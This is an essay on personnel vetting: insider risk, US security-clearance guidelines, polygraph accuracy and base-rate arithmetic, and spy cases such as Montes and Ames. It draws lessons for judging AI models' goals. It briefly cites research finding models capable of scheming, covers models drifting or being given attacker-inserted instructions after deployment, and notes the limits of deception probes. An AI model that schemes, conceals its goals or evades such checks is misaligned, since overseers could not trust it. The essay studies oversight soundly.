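# Vetting people for hidden loyalty and intent, and what it offers for assessing the goals of AI models

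## What vetting tries to find out, and why competence does not show it

Vetting means checking whether to trust someone with access to something valuable, such as state secrets, a payroll or the controls of an airliner. It concerns what the person will do with that access, whereas exams, trial shifts and licence tests establish whether they can do the job. Governments and airlines have built elaborate systems for vetting, including security clearances, polygraph tests, programmes that watch for staff misconduct, and fitness checks on pilots. AI developers now face a similar problem with the models they build.

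A shop owner hiring a bookkeeper can give each applicant a box of receipts and see who balances the accounts. This shows who can keep books, but not whether the person hired will one day pay invoices from a supplier that does not exist. The test may even favour the applicant best able to hide such payments, since hiding them takes the same skill.

Work psychologists also distinguish maximum performance (what people can do) from typical performance (what they will do). In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson gave 138 participants an internet-search task and found that motivation rose significantly under the maximum-performance condition. The experiment did not test loyalty. But if a test can make people try harder, it may also make them behave better, and then good conduct during the test is weak evidence of how they will behave in the months that follow.

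### Insiders and insider risk

People who study this problem call the dishonest bookkeeper an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm. Paul Martin once headed the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London. On their account, an organisation trusts people by giving them legitimate access to things it values, and an insider exploits that access or intends to. They say the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Insider risk is the security risk that comes from trusting people or AI systems, where security risk means the amount of harm that is likely if nobody does more to prevent it.

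Official usage is broader. Since May 2023 NPSA, the British authority on physical and personnel security, has used "insider" for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It uses "insider threat" only for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. NPSA changed its definition partly because careless staff cause harm as well as malicious ones. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise counts as an insider anyone an organisation has supplied with a computer or network access. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying intent. An employee who loses a laptop on a train and one who sells the customer list may have identical access, but only the seller had a motive for vetting to find. A latent intent is a motive or goal that present behaviour does not reveal.

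Insiders can do more damage than outsiders because they already have access, know how the organisation works and may have authority over colleagues. The damage is often physical. CREST's *ten top tips on insider risk*, from a British centre for research on security threats, reports that insiders have killed many hundreds of people, and its examples include suicidal pilots who deliberately crashed their airliners. The co-pilot who destroyed Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015 held a valid licence and knew how to fly the aeroplane.

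### What a skills test measures

Martin and Mercer use "trust" to mean accepting vulnerability because one expects good things of someone else. They adopt a widely used model in which a person's trustworthiness has four dimensions. *Benign intentions* means that the person wishes you or your organisation well. *Integrity* means that the person generally treats others according to acceptable ethical standards. *Competence* is the ability to do what others expect, and *consistency* is reliably doing what one has said one will do.

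A skills test measures competence. A long run of tests might add some evidence of consistency, at least in the sense of steady work, but it doesn't show whether a person has benign intentions or integrity. A person can have either of these without the other. Someone with a strong political conviction might never cheat on an expense claim but still hand documents to a foreign government. Fischer's *Espionage*, written in the 1990s, summarised a US Defense Department database of 117 Americans involved in espionage since the Second World War. The main apparent motive was money for 52 per cent of them and ideology for 18 per cent.

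High competence does not offset doubts about the other dimensions, because it makes a hostile employee more dangerous. A good record can also make people less watchful. Martin and Mercer argue that users of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may over-trust a model that is nearly always accurate and so overlook the one falsehood that does serious damage.

### Three ways of missing intent

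A check on someone's intentions can fail because the person *hid them from the start*. For example, a hostile state may send an agent to apply for a post with a prepared life story and a clean record. The intent already exists at the time of the check, so a better investigation could in principle uncover it.

Vetting can also fail because the intent formed after the check. A better investigation would not have helped, because there was nothing to find yet. This appears to be the usual case. Martin and Mercer write that most known human insiders became active after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common, though they give no figure.

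The interviews that Fischer describes support the same conclusion. Under Project Slammer, US agencies sent clinical psychologists and counterintelligence specialists to question imprisoned spies. Thirty agreed to take part, and each went through several hours of psychological testing and discussion. None had entered a position of trust intending to spy. Typically, a psychologically vulnerable person took a sensitive job, later ran into a crisis, and turned to espionage as a way out. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. His mother had died suddenly about a year before the diagnosis.

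Thirty volunteers from a prison population are a skewed sample. The researchers could not interview spies who had never been caught, and professional infiltrators are probably harder to catch and less willing to talk. The prisoners also had reason to present themselves as decent employees who had broken under strain. The database of 117 cases helps somewhat, because it did not depend on their cooperation. It recorded how the spying began for 116 people, of whom 73 had volunteered, 17 had followed family or friends into it, and only 26 had been recruited by foreign intelligence services. These figures are evidence against the idea of the spy as a foreign plant, but they do not show when each volunteer first thought of spying.

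The remaining possibility is that the intent *shows only under conditions the check did not create*. The bookkeeper may behave honestly while the owner reads every invoice, yet have been ready all along to steal once he stops. An interview cannot reproduce the month when the owner is in hospital and nobody reads them. In the model that CREST reproduces from a textbook by Martin, insider behaviour develops from internal and external factors combined with trigger events and opportunity. A check before hiring can examine the applicant's character and past, but the triggers and opportunities mostly lie in the future.

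It is often hard to tell whether someone has formed a new intent or was already willing to act and had lacked an occasion. Dolce had a history of psychiatric trouble before his wife fell ill. Her illness may have produced the intent, or it may have exposed a weakness that a harder test might have found earlier. An employer has to check again later if the intent is new, but if the willingness was there from the beginning, the employer could try to reproduce the conditions that exposed it in advance.

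### Before and after access

Organisations can apply safeguards before and after they grant someone access. Martin and Mercer call these pre-trust and in-trust measures. Before deciding, an employer may inspect identity documents, look for criminal convictions, verify the applicant's qualifications and past jobs, and ask about large debts or links to hostile groups. Once the person has started work, it may monitor how staff use its computers, give colleagues a confidential way to report worries, and offer help to people in difficulty. Both kinds of measure depend on governance and workplace culture, which Martin and Mercer treat as the foundations of the system.

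In ordinary speech, "vetting" often means only the checks made before a person is trusted. In government it also covers scrutiny after that point, as RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary from a London defence think tank, explains. Relying on the earlier checks is a weakness, according to the commentary, because a record check is good only up to the date it was made, and British policy allows ten years to pass before a formal review of the clearance level known as Security Clearance. A blank record is also weak evidence of past honesty, since the person may have done things that nobody wrote down.

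If most insiders turn after joining, pre-trust measures cannot catch most of them. But screening may still keep infiltrators out, which would partly explain why few appear among the known cases. Employers may have turned some away, and others may never have applied. Known cases are also a poor guide to insiders as a whole. CREST observes that the number of insiders an organisation has found reflects its ability to find them, and some of the most capable may never be found.

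### Reading the result of a test

Every check produces some errors, and four statistical terms describe them. Suppose an egg packer has 1,000 eggs, of which 10 have a hairline crack. The *base rate*, the share of those tested that have the trait the test looks for, is 1 per cent. She holds each egg up to a lamp and sets aside any that look cracked. She catches 9 of the 10 cracked eggs, so her test has a *sensitivity* of 90 per cent. In vetting, sensitivity is the share of real offenders that a test flags.

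She also sets aside 99 of the 990 sound eggs because they have harmless marks on their shells. Each of these is a *false positive*, like an innocent person or a sound AI model that a test flags. Her reject tray now holds 108 eggs, and only 9 of them are cracked. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the trait, which here is 9 in 108, or about 8 per cent.

If half of the 1,000 eggs have cracks instead, and her lamp and eye are as good as before, she sets aside 450 cracked eggs and 50 sound ones. The positive predictive value rises to 90 per cent. That value depends on how common the trait is, so someone who knows only the sensitivity cannot say how likely a flagged egg is to be cracked.

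Known betrayal of state secrets is rare. Searching open sources, Fischer found fewer than 120 acknowledged cases of American espionage since 1945. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, later counted 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, a category that also includes leaks and breaches of export law. Neither count gives a base rate, which would require knowing how many people had access over the same period and how many spies went undiscovered. But both counts are tiny compared with the millions of Americans who have held clearances over those decades.

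### Why the question arises for AI models

Companies now give AI models the kind of access they used to give only to staff. A model may read internal documents, write and run code, and take actions in other software with little supervision. Many tests measure whether it can do such work, including standard benchmarks for reading comprehension, reasoning and programming. It is harder to establish what the model will do with its access, because developers do not write its goals into it directly. The goals come from training, first on enormous quantities of text and then on examples and human ratings that steer the model towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Nobody can read these goals directly from the finished system. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier commentary by Martin and Mercer, notes that an AI system's behaviour emerges from a complex whole,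 so its software code does not directly explain it. Martin and Mercer think the same is true of people, and they propose that security staff treat AI models as possible insiders.

Misalignment is the state in which an AI model pursues goals that its developer or deployer did not intend. The definition does not require malice, or even a mind, and Martin and Mercer's writings are in tension over whether models have either. Their commentary cites research that found some models already capable of scheming. In their longer paper, they argue that misleading output from a language model is no sign of deceitful intent, because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They also find "benign intentions" less clear-cut for AI than the other three dimensions of trustworthiness. An organisation whose model sends out the payroll file suffers the same loss whichever view is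 right. It still has to judge what the model will do once it has access, and a judgement made before deployment can go out of date, as it can with an employee. Martin and Mercer explain that a sound model might go wrong after deployment if it meets new data, if well-meaning developers gradually alter its instructions, or if an attacker slips in others.

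## How a security clearance decision infers loyalty from a person's record

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information. The United States publishes its rules for granting one, and they show how officials use the facts of a person's life to predict how that person will handle secrets.

### From questionnaire to appeal

The applicant first fills in a questionnaire, which for decades has been the Standard Form 86 (SF-86). It covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health, in many cases over the past seven or ten years. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime. The government is now moving to the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. In May 2026 the trade news site Executive Gov reported that contractors under continuous vetting (automated, repeated record checks on people who already hold a clearance) must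 submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

Investigators then check the applicant's answers by searching police, court and credit records. For the higher levels of clearance, they also interview the applicant, colleagues and neighbours. The investigators do not decide whether to grant the clearance.

In adjudication, an official uses the background investigation to decide whether a person may have access to classified information. Since June 2017 adjudicators have worked from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who signed the directive in December 2016 to replace the earlier standards, according to the Department of Energy. An archived list of directives, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance*, shows a 2020 revision of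 the polygraph rules but no revision of SEAD 4. In July 2026 the government's online version of federal regulations, which is not the official legal edition, still carried the superseded rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (1998).

If the adjudicator finds against someone, the agency sends a statement of reasons, and the person can reply. *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense* (Carney and Marshall-Mies, 2000) describes how appeals then worked in that department. Soldiers and civilian staff could appeal to a three-member board, in writing or by appearing before an administrative judge who advised the board. Employees of defence contractors could have a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. The boards ruled against the appellant in 75 per cent of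 about 290 cases a year, and the judges who heard contractors' cases did so in 70 per cent of about 295. The courts offer little further help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and it left the substance of such decisions largely to the executive.

### The thirteen guidelines

SEAD 4 contains thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M. They fall roughly into four groups according to what they measure.

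| What they measure | Guidelines | What may count against an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | A (allegiance to the United States), C (foreign preference) | Supporting espionage or sabotage; serving a foreign government against US interests |
| Vulnerability to pressure | B (foreign influence), D (sexual behaviour), F (financial considerations), L (outside activities) | A relative whom a foreign state could threaten; large debts; a secret that invites blackmail |
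| Reliability | G (alcohol), H (drugs), I (psychological conditions) | Drinking on duty; abandoning prescribed treatment |
| Past rule-breaking | E (personal conduct), J (criminal conduct), K (handling protected information), M (use of information technology) | False answers on a security form; crimes; careless treatment of secrets |

The groups overlap. Debt can expose a person to bribery, and it can also be a sign of poor self-control. Illegal drug use is a health problem and also breaks the rules.

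Only the first group is about loyalty itself. The Security Executive Agent acknowledges, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Support for a terrorist group is one such indicator. Yet the adjudicator has to reach a positive finding that the applicant is an acceptable security risk. In practice, adjudicators have to rely on the absence of bad signs, together with evidence of honesty and steadiness, in place of evidence of loyalty.

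Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. Adjudicators apply all the guidelines under the whole-person concept, which requires them to weigh favourable and unfavourable facts from a person's life together. They consider nine factors. Three concern the conduct: its seriousness, its circumstances, and how often and how recently it occurred. Three concern the person: age and maturity at the time, whether he or she took part willingly, and the motive. The other three concern future risk: signs of lasting change, the scope for pressure or blackmail, and the chance that the conduct will recur.

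Adjudicators may approve access only when it is clearly consistent with national security, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, whereas a criminal court resolves doubt in favour of the defendant. Under this rule, the government turns away some trustworthy people (false positives) in order to admit fewer spies. Adjudicators can refuse access because of one serious matter, or several small ones that together suggest bad judgement.

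The files that adjudicators work from rarely give a full picture of a person, because investigators look mainly for disqualifying facts and for circumstances that might excuse them. One senior adjudicator told Carney and Marshall-Mies that the "whole-person" concept was "more myth than reality".

### A worked case: debts and an omitted friend

Suppose Nora Feld, a 34-year-old software engineer, applies for a job that needs a Top Secret clearance. She owes $60,000, most of it overdue. She reports the debt on her questionnaire but lists no foreign contacts. A former flatmate then tells the investigator that Feld talks every week to an old university friend, who is a citizen of a country known to seek American secrets and works for its trade ministry. When the investigator raises the friendship, Feld admits that she left it out because she feared it would delay her application.

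Feld's debts come under guideline F, which lists both an inability to pay and a history of missed payments. The worry is that people in financial trouble may break the law for money. Feld fell into debt after her husband lost his job and then needed an operation, and she has kept to a repayment plan for the past year. Guideline F makes allowances for debts that arose largely from events beyond a person's control, if the person acted responsibly, and for good-faith efforts to repay. An adjudicator could reasonably treat this concern as resolved.

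The friendship comes under guideline B. A foreign contact is a concern under this guideline if it creates a heightened risk of manipulation or pressure, but it is not automatically disqualifying. Casual and infrequent contact would have helped Feld's case, but she and her friend talk every week. His government job makes the concern more serious, as does her debt, because someone who needs money is easier to tempt. She could still argue that the friendship is unlikely ever to force her to choose between her friend and her country.

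The omission comes under guideline E, which covers deliberately omitting relevant facts from a security questionnaire. That condition would not apply if Feld had misread the question, but she has admitted her motive. She could have mitigated the concern by promptly correcting the form before anyone confronted her, but she waited until the investigator asked.

Her omission of a foreign tie may well count more against her than the debt, which is now shrinking and was largely caused by an illness in the family. She chose freely to leave the tie out, and did so recently and for her own benefit. Vetting depends on what applicants disclose about themselves, so the omission also damages the process, and the Security Executive Agent warns that intentional falsification may predict how well a person will protect secrets. Of everything in her file, the omission most resembles the behaviour the government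 fears, because she hid the tie from security officials when the truth might have hurt her. Anyone who learned of the concealment could also use it against her.

The adjudicator would probably refuse Feld a clearance. If she had listed the friend, the adjudicator might have granted it despite her debts and the friendship, perhaps with a warning about future conduct.

### What counts against people in practice

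Carney and Marshall-Mies surveyed 244 Defense Department officials who decide clearance cases or hear appeals. They asked how often officials applied each guideline, but did not publish how many denials each one led to. Adjudicators dealt with money, crime, personal conduct, alcohol and drugs every day or every week. Foreign influence, foreign preference, mental health and sexual behaviour came up at least monthly. Allegiance came up once a quarter or less.

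Unclear wording does not explain this, because 89 per cent of the officials rated the allegiance guideline clear or very clear. But only 46 per cent thought that investigations supplied, to a great or very great extent, the information needed to apply it. For finances, the figure was 60 per cent. Officials know what disloyalty would look like, but they seldom have evidence of it. Bank statements and arrest records are far easier to collect, so most decisions rest on proxies, other traits that officials take as signs of loyalty.

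Refusals were also rare. In 1998 the department issued 308,495 Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances and denied 890, or about 3 in every 1,000. It also revoked 1,818. These figures understate the effect of vetting, because another 14,703 cases with disqualifying facts ended without a decision when the person left the department's authority. Some of those people may have withdrawn because they expected to fail. If all these cases were counted as refusals, refusals and revocations together would still make up only about 4 per cent of the year's cases. The figures are old, and the guidelines have since changed.

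### Agreement between adjudicators

Even if the proxies are sound, a decision should not depend on who reviews the file. Carney and Marshall-Mies tested whether it does in July 1999. They took real cases, removed the names and chose thirteen, one for each guideline, looking for cases that could as easily be decided either way. Fourteen senior adjudicators and one administrative judge then decided each case independently.

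On average, 81 per cent of the adjudicators reached the same decision on a case, or about 12 out of 15. Since there were only two possible answers, 15 people deciding by coin toss would produce a majority of about nine on average, or 60 per cent. The adjudicators agreed clearly more often than that, even though the cases were chosen for their difficulty. They were unanimous on the allegiance case and on one about misuse of computers, but split evenly over a case about alcohol. One case, like Feld's, combined money trouble with a problem of personal conduct. Two-thirds of those who judged it would have refused the clearance, as the department had done.

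Agreement was lower with the department's own decisions, which were available for nine cases. On average, only 62 per cent of the participants agreed with them. Most of the gap comes from two cases in which the department granted a clearance that more than 85 per cent of the participants would have refused. In one, the applicant had expressed a preference for a foreign country but had done none of the things on the guideline's list, such as holding a second citizenship. In the other, a mental condition had passed and the sexual behaviour at issue was legal. Experienced adjudicators seem to agree fairly well except when a person's circumstances do not fit the written conditions.

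### Whether the guidelines predict betrayal

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and agreement among adjudicators doesn't show that it does. Fifteen adjudicators could all agree that left-handed people can't be trusted with secrets, and all be wrong. To show that the guidelines are valid, a researcher would have to show that people with large debts, for example, later betray secrets more often than people without them.

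It is hard to test whether the guidelines predict betrayal. The government turns away the applicants who look worst, so nobody learns what they would have done with access. Among those it admits, known betrayal is so rare that even a very large group would yield only a handful of cases. The opinions that Carney and Marshall-Mies collected don't provide such a test either. Officials rated the financial guideline the most adequate of the thirteen, but they were judging how clear, usable and complete it was and how well investigations supported it, without any record of who later spied.

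The best available evidence starts with known spies and looks back at their records. Herbig's tables, from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, cover 209 such Americans, grouped by when their offences began. When they began, 138 of the 209 held a clearance, 95 of them at Top Secret level. These figures don't give a failure rate for vetting, because nobody knows how many future spies the system rejected, and many of the 138 may have been loyal when an adjudicator approved them. About half of those who began in 1990 or later were 40 or older at the time, so a check at the start of their careers could have been decades out of date.

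Clearance decisions also don't cover people who never needed a clearance. The share of offenders without one rose from 18 per cent among those who began offending before 1980 to 43 per cent among those who began after 1989. Part of the rise reflects what Herbig counted, since the later group includes more people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets.

Her figures on motive give the financial guideline some support, but less in recent cases. Money was a motive for 41 per cent of those who began spying before 1980, 45 per cent of those who began in the 1980s, and 28 per cent of those who began later. In this last group, divided loyalties were the next most common motive, at 22 per cent, and 68 per cent of the group received no payment. Also, a well-paid official with a perfect credit record can still be greedy, because wanting money is different from being in debt.

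Above all, Herbig has no comparison group of loyal employees. Suppose a quarter of spies had serious debts when they began spying. If a quarter of loyal clearance holders also have serious debts, debt doesn't help predict who will spy. If only one in fifty does, debt is a useful warning sign, but nearly everyone with serious debts would still be loyal because spies are so rare.

*The Changing Face*, Secrecy News' account of the 2008 edition of Herbig's study, reports that 65 per cent of American spies were native born. The remaining 35 per cent is well above the proportion of US residents born abroad, which was roughly one in eight at the time. The suspicion of foreign ties behind guideline B may therefore be partly justified, though the great majority of naturalised citizens never spy. But foreign intelligence services seek out people with such ties, and American investigators may watch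 those people more closely, which would also raise their share of the known cases.

One of Herbig's cases shows how much the system depends on people telling the truth about themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old retired army officer, was working as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance when he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student. He gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he listed her on the forms, but under a masculine version of her name. An honest report would have alerted security staff to the relationship, as it would have in Feld's case. A rule that punishes concealment is therefore sensible, but it catches only people whose concealment is discovered.

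### Ana Montes

Ana Montes concealed far more, and for much longer. In 1984 she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a part-time graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, where she became friends with Marta Rita Velazquez. Cuban intelligence had recruited Velazquez the year before, and she assessed Montes and then recruited her. Herbig recounts that in March 1985 the two women flew to Madrid, collected false passports from Cuban agents and travelled via Prague to Cuba. There they trained in coded radio messages and took practice polygraph tests.

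Later that year Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, as an analyst. She became its leading specialist on Cuba and won official awards. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty the following March and received a 25-year sentence. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) attributes her espionage to what she saw as moral imperatives.

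The DIA missed an intent that Montes already had when she arrived. She had entered federal service in 1979, five years before Cuba recruited her, so a check at that time could not have found a plan to spy. By 1985, a check could have found a recruiter, a secret journey and a set of false papers, any of which would very probably end an application under today's guidelines. But an adjudicator can weigh only what is in the file. The people who knew the truth had every reason to keep it out, so a good reference from a close friend is weak evidence of loyalty if that friend is the recruiter.

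The DIA reinvestigated Montes in 1991 but did not detect her spying, and she kept her post for another ten years. The proxies would not necessarily have pointed to someone like her, because a person who spies from conviction may pay every bill on time, stay sober and never break a minor rule, and a disciplined agent has good reason to live that way.

### Loyal to whom?

Montes was loyal, but not to the country that employed her. Any judgement of loyalty has to specify what the person should be loyal to, and American governments have defined that differently at different times.

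In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal civilian employees. Loyalty boards heard the cases and could count against an employee any membership of, or sympathetic association with, groups that the Attorney General had listed as subversive. The accused often could not find out who had informed on them. President Eisenhower replaced this scheme in 1953 with Executive Order 10450. *The Origins of SEAD 4*, a history by the law firm Tully Legal, explains that the order required a person's employment to be "clearly consistent with the interest of national security", a test that survives almost word for word in SEAD 4. Officials could now remove someone as a security risk without finding them disloyal.

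The wider test allowed agencies to act on the prejudices of the period. The 1953 order listed "sexual perversion" among its grounds, and agencies used it to dismiss gay employees. SEAD 4 forbids any adverse inference based solely on sexual orientation. Attitudes to foreign ties have changed too. The 1998 guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations listed exercising dual citizenship and possessing a foreign passport as possible grounds for refusal. Under SEAD 4, a second citizenship does not disqualify anyone without evidence of concealment or of a conflict with US interests.

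The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 a three-member board of the Atomic Energy Commission found him to be a loyal citizen but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one. Its majority cited defects in his character and his associations with Communists. It relied heavily on a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, which he later admitted inventing, so his offence was partly the same as Feld's.

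But the board had also held against Oppenheimer his lack of enthusiasm for building the hydrogen bomb, though the government had asked for his advice on that policy. The Commission's majority said it did not rely on this ground, but the suspicion that officials were punishing an opponent persisted. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because she found that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

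The same suspicion returned in January 2025, when President Trump ordered clearances revoked for former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. The letter suggested that Russia might be behind the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In the order, Trump accused the signatories of misusing their standing to influence the election. In August his administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials. *Trump Revokes Security Clearances of 37 Intelligence Officials*, from the news aggregator Improve the News, summarises the arguments on both sides. Supporters said that the officials had betrayed their oath by using classified information for partisan ends, and that a clearance is a privilege which depends on commitment to constitutional principles. Critics said the administration was plainly politicising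 the clearance process.

If an official did misuse classified information, guideline K already covers it, and an adjudicator could test the accusation against evidence. SEAD 4 requires trained adjudicators to judge each case on its own merits, and agencies must offer at least a basic review afterwards. But the directive gives nobody a right to enforce those rules against the government, so the protection depends largely on whether the executive chooses to follow its own procedure. Signing a letter that damages a president's campaign may be evidence of a person's attitude to that president, but it is weak evidence that the person would pass secrets to a foreign state.

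## The polygraph and the arithmetic of rare offenders

Clearance decisions depend heavily on what people disclose about themselves, so governments have long wanted a way to tell when someone is lying. American agencies use the polygraph for this on job applicants, current employees and criminal suspects.

### What the instrument records

A polygraph records changes in a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a February 2009 briefing for Congress, points out that the machine does not detect lies. The examiner compares the person's reactions to the important questions with those to other questions, and takes a stronger reaction to the important ones as a sign of deception.

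The examiner therefore infers from the chart that a question disturbed the person, and then that it disturbed them because they lied. The second inference is much weaker. Suppose a shop owner sends two applicants for a bookkeeping job to a polygraph examiner, who asks whether they have ever stolen from an employer. One has, and his heart races because he fears being caught. The other has not, but her heart also races because she knows she won't get the job if her chart looks bad, so the two charts may look the same.

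A committee of scientists reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that almost a century of research gave little reason to expect very high accuracy. Liars often fear being disbelieved, but so do truthful people, and anxiety about the test affects the same measurements. Some evidence suggested that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others already believe guilty, may react as examiners expect liars to react. If so, the test is least reliable for the people who most need it to clear them. Examinees can also try to influence the results, which the report describes as a potentially serious threat to accuracy.

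### Known incidents and general screening

A question about a known incident usually has a clear answer. If a file disappeared, each employee knows whether they took it. The examiner may also be able to use details that only the culprit would recognise. If innocent employees don't know that the missing file was green, the examiner can see whether a suspect reacts more strongly to green than to other colours.

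Screening doesn't start from a known incident, so the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An engineer who once mentioned a project's code name to his wife may not know whether that counts. He could answer "no" and feel that he is lying, though the agency would not have cared, or answer "yes" and start an inquiry into something trivial. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers to such questions.

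Screening job applicants also requires predicting what they will do. An examiner might establish that an applicant once took illegal drugs and lied about it, but would still need evidence that such people are more likely to become spies. Even a perfect lie detector would pass an applicant who decides to sell secrets five years later, because the applicant would be telling the truth when denying any plan to spy.

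### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council measured accuracy using 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes staged by researchers. In four of them, examiners followed the incident with general questions like those used in screening. The council found only one field study with direct evidence on the accuracy of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding.

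The studies probably make the polygraph look better than it is. In a laboratory, a volunteer who lies about a mock theft has little to lose, and researchers can keep conditions much more uniform than in real investigations. In studies of real cases, researchers often cannot establish independently who was lying, and some examiners already knew the other evidence. In some cases the test also affected the outcome used to judge it. A guilty suspect who fails may confess under questioning, which then counts as proof that the test was right, while a guilty suspect who passes may go home and never be counted as an error.

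The reviewers nevertheless concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have no training in defeating them. They thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, and too low for federal agencies to rely on.

Examiners dispute this. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American Polygraph Association, their largest professional body in the United States, cited 80 research projects since 1980 that found accuracy between 80 and 98 per cent. The association conceded that most of them studied specific incidents, but argued that screening records the same bodily measures and may rest on the same psychology, so accuracy should not fall much. The CIA has said that classified research supports its use of the polygraph, but outsiders cannot check that claim.

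### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A test can perform well above chance and still be nearly useless for finding spies, because spies are rare. The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies.

It assumed a polygraph with an *accuracy index* of 0.90. The index is 0.5 for a test no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect test. An index of 0.90 means that if an examiner tests one liar and one truthful person, each picked at random, the liar will have the more suspicious chart nine times out of ten. It does not mean that 90 percent of results are correct. The reviewers did not expect the polygraph to do this well in practice.

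An examiner must also decide how suspicious a chart has to be before the person fails. With a strict threshold, even a modest reaction counts as a failure. The examiner then catches 8 of the 10 spies, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, but also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 per cent of them. Altogether 1,606 people fail. The positive predictive value, the share of those flagged who are real offenders, is

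8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 8 ÷ 1,606 ≈ 0.5 per cent.

Only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail the polygraph are spies, about 1 in 200, and the agency has to investigate all 1,606 to find them.

With a lenient threshold, only a very strong reaction counts. Just 39 loyal employees now fail, but so do only 2 of the spies, and the positive predictive value is

2 ÷ (2 + 39) = 2 ÷ 41 ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The agency has far fewer innocent people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies have passed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the agency would need a more accurate test.

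The lenient test gives the correct result for more than 99.5 per cent of the workforce, but an agency that declared everyone loyal without testing them would be right for 99.9 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test when almost everyone is innocent.

The same polygraph looks much better in a criminal investigation. Suppose the police test 10,000 suspects, half of whom are guilty. With the strict threshold, they again catch 80 per cent of the guilty, which is now 4,000 people, and wrongly fail 16 per cent of the innocent, which is 800 people. The positive predictive value is 4,000 ÷ 4,800, or 83 per cent.

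| 10,000 people tested | Threshold | Guilty who fail | Innocent who fail | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 10 of them spies | Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Employees, 10 of them spies | Lenient | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Strict | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Lenient | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

With the strict threshold, a guilty person is five times as likely to fail as an innocent one (80 per cent against 16 per cent), so a failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by five. The odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1 for a suspect, and from 1:999 to about 1:200 for an employee. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the employee was so unlikely to be guilty before the test that guilt is still very unlikely after it.

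A pass is also weak evidence. At the lenient threshold, it lowers the chance that a given employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245, so an official has little more reason to clear the employee than before the test.

Better accuracy would help, but the improvement would have to be enormous. If an agency wanted half of those who failed to be spies, while still catching 8 of the 10 spies, it could fail only 8 of its 9,990 loyal employees. The imaginary polygraph fails 1,598. Even the American Polygraph Association's highest accuracy figure would not be enough. If 98 per cent of spies failed and 98 per cent of loyal employees passed, the agency would probably catch all 10 spies, but about 200 loyal employees would fail too.

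The exact numbers in the example depend on a simplified statistical model, and the National Research Council warned readers not to take them literally. Nobody knows the true base rate, but the council judged that the rate for major threats in American security agencies was almost certainly far below 1 per cent, even if there were ten times as many spies as the press had reported. The rate is probably much higher for lesser offences, such as telling a spouse a secret, so a positive result is more credible when the question is about a common lapse. The general conclusion holds for any test of similar accuracy, including the probes that researchers use to look for deception inside AI models.

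### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and sold secrets to Moscow for the last nine of them. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he did more damage to American security than any other spy in the agency's history. The committee blamed the CIA's failures in the case for the loss of agents, ten of whom the Soviet Union executed. While he was spying, Ames took two routine polygraph tests, and the CIA passed him both times.

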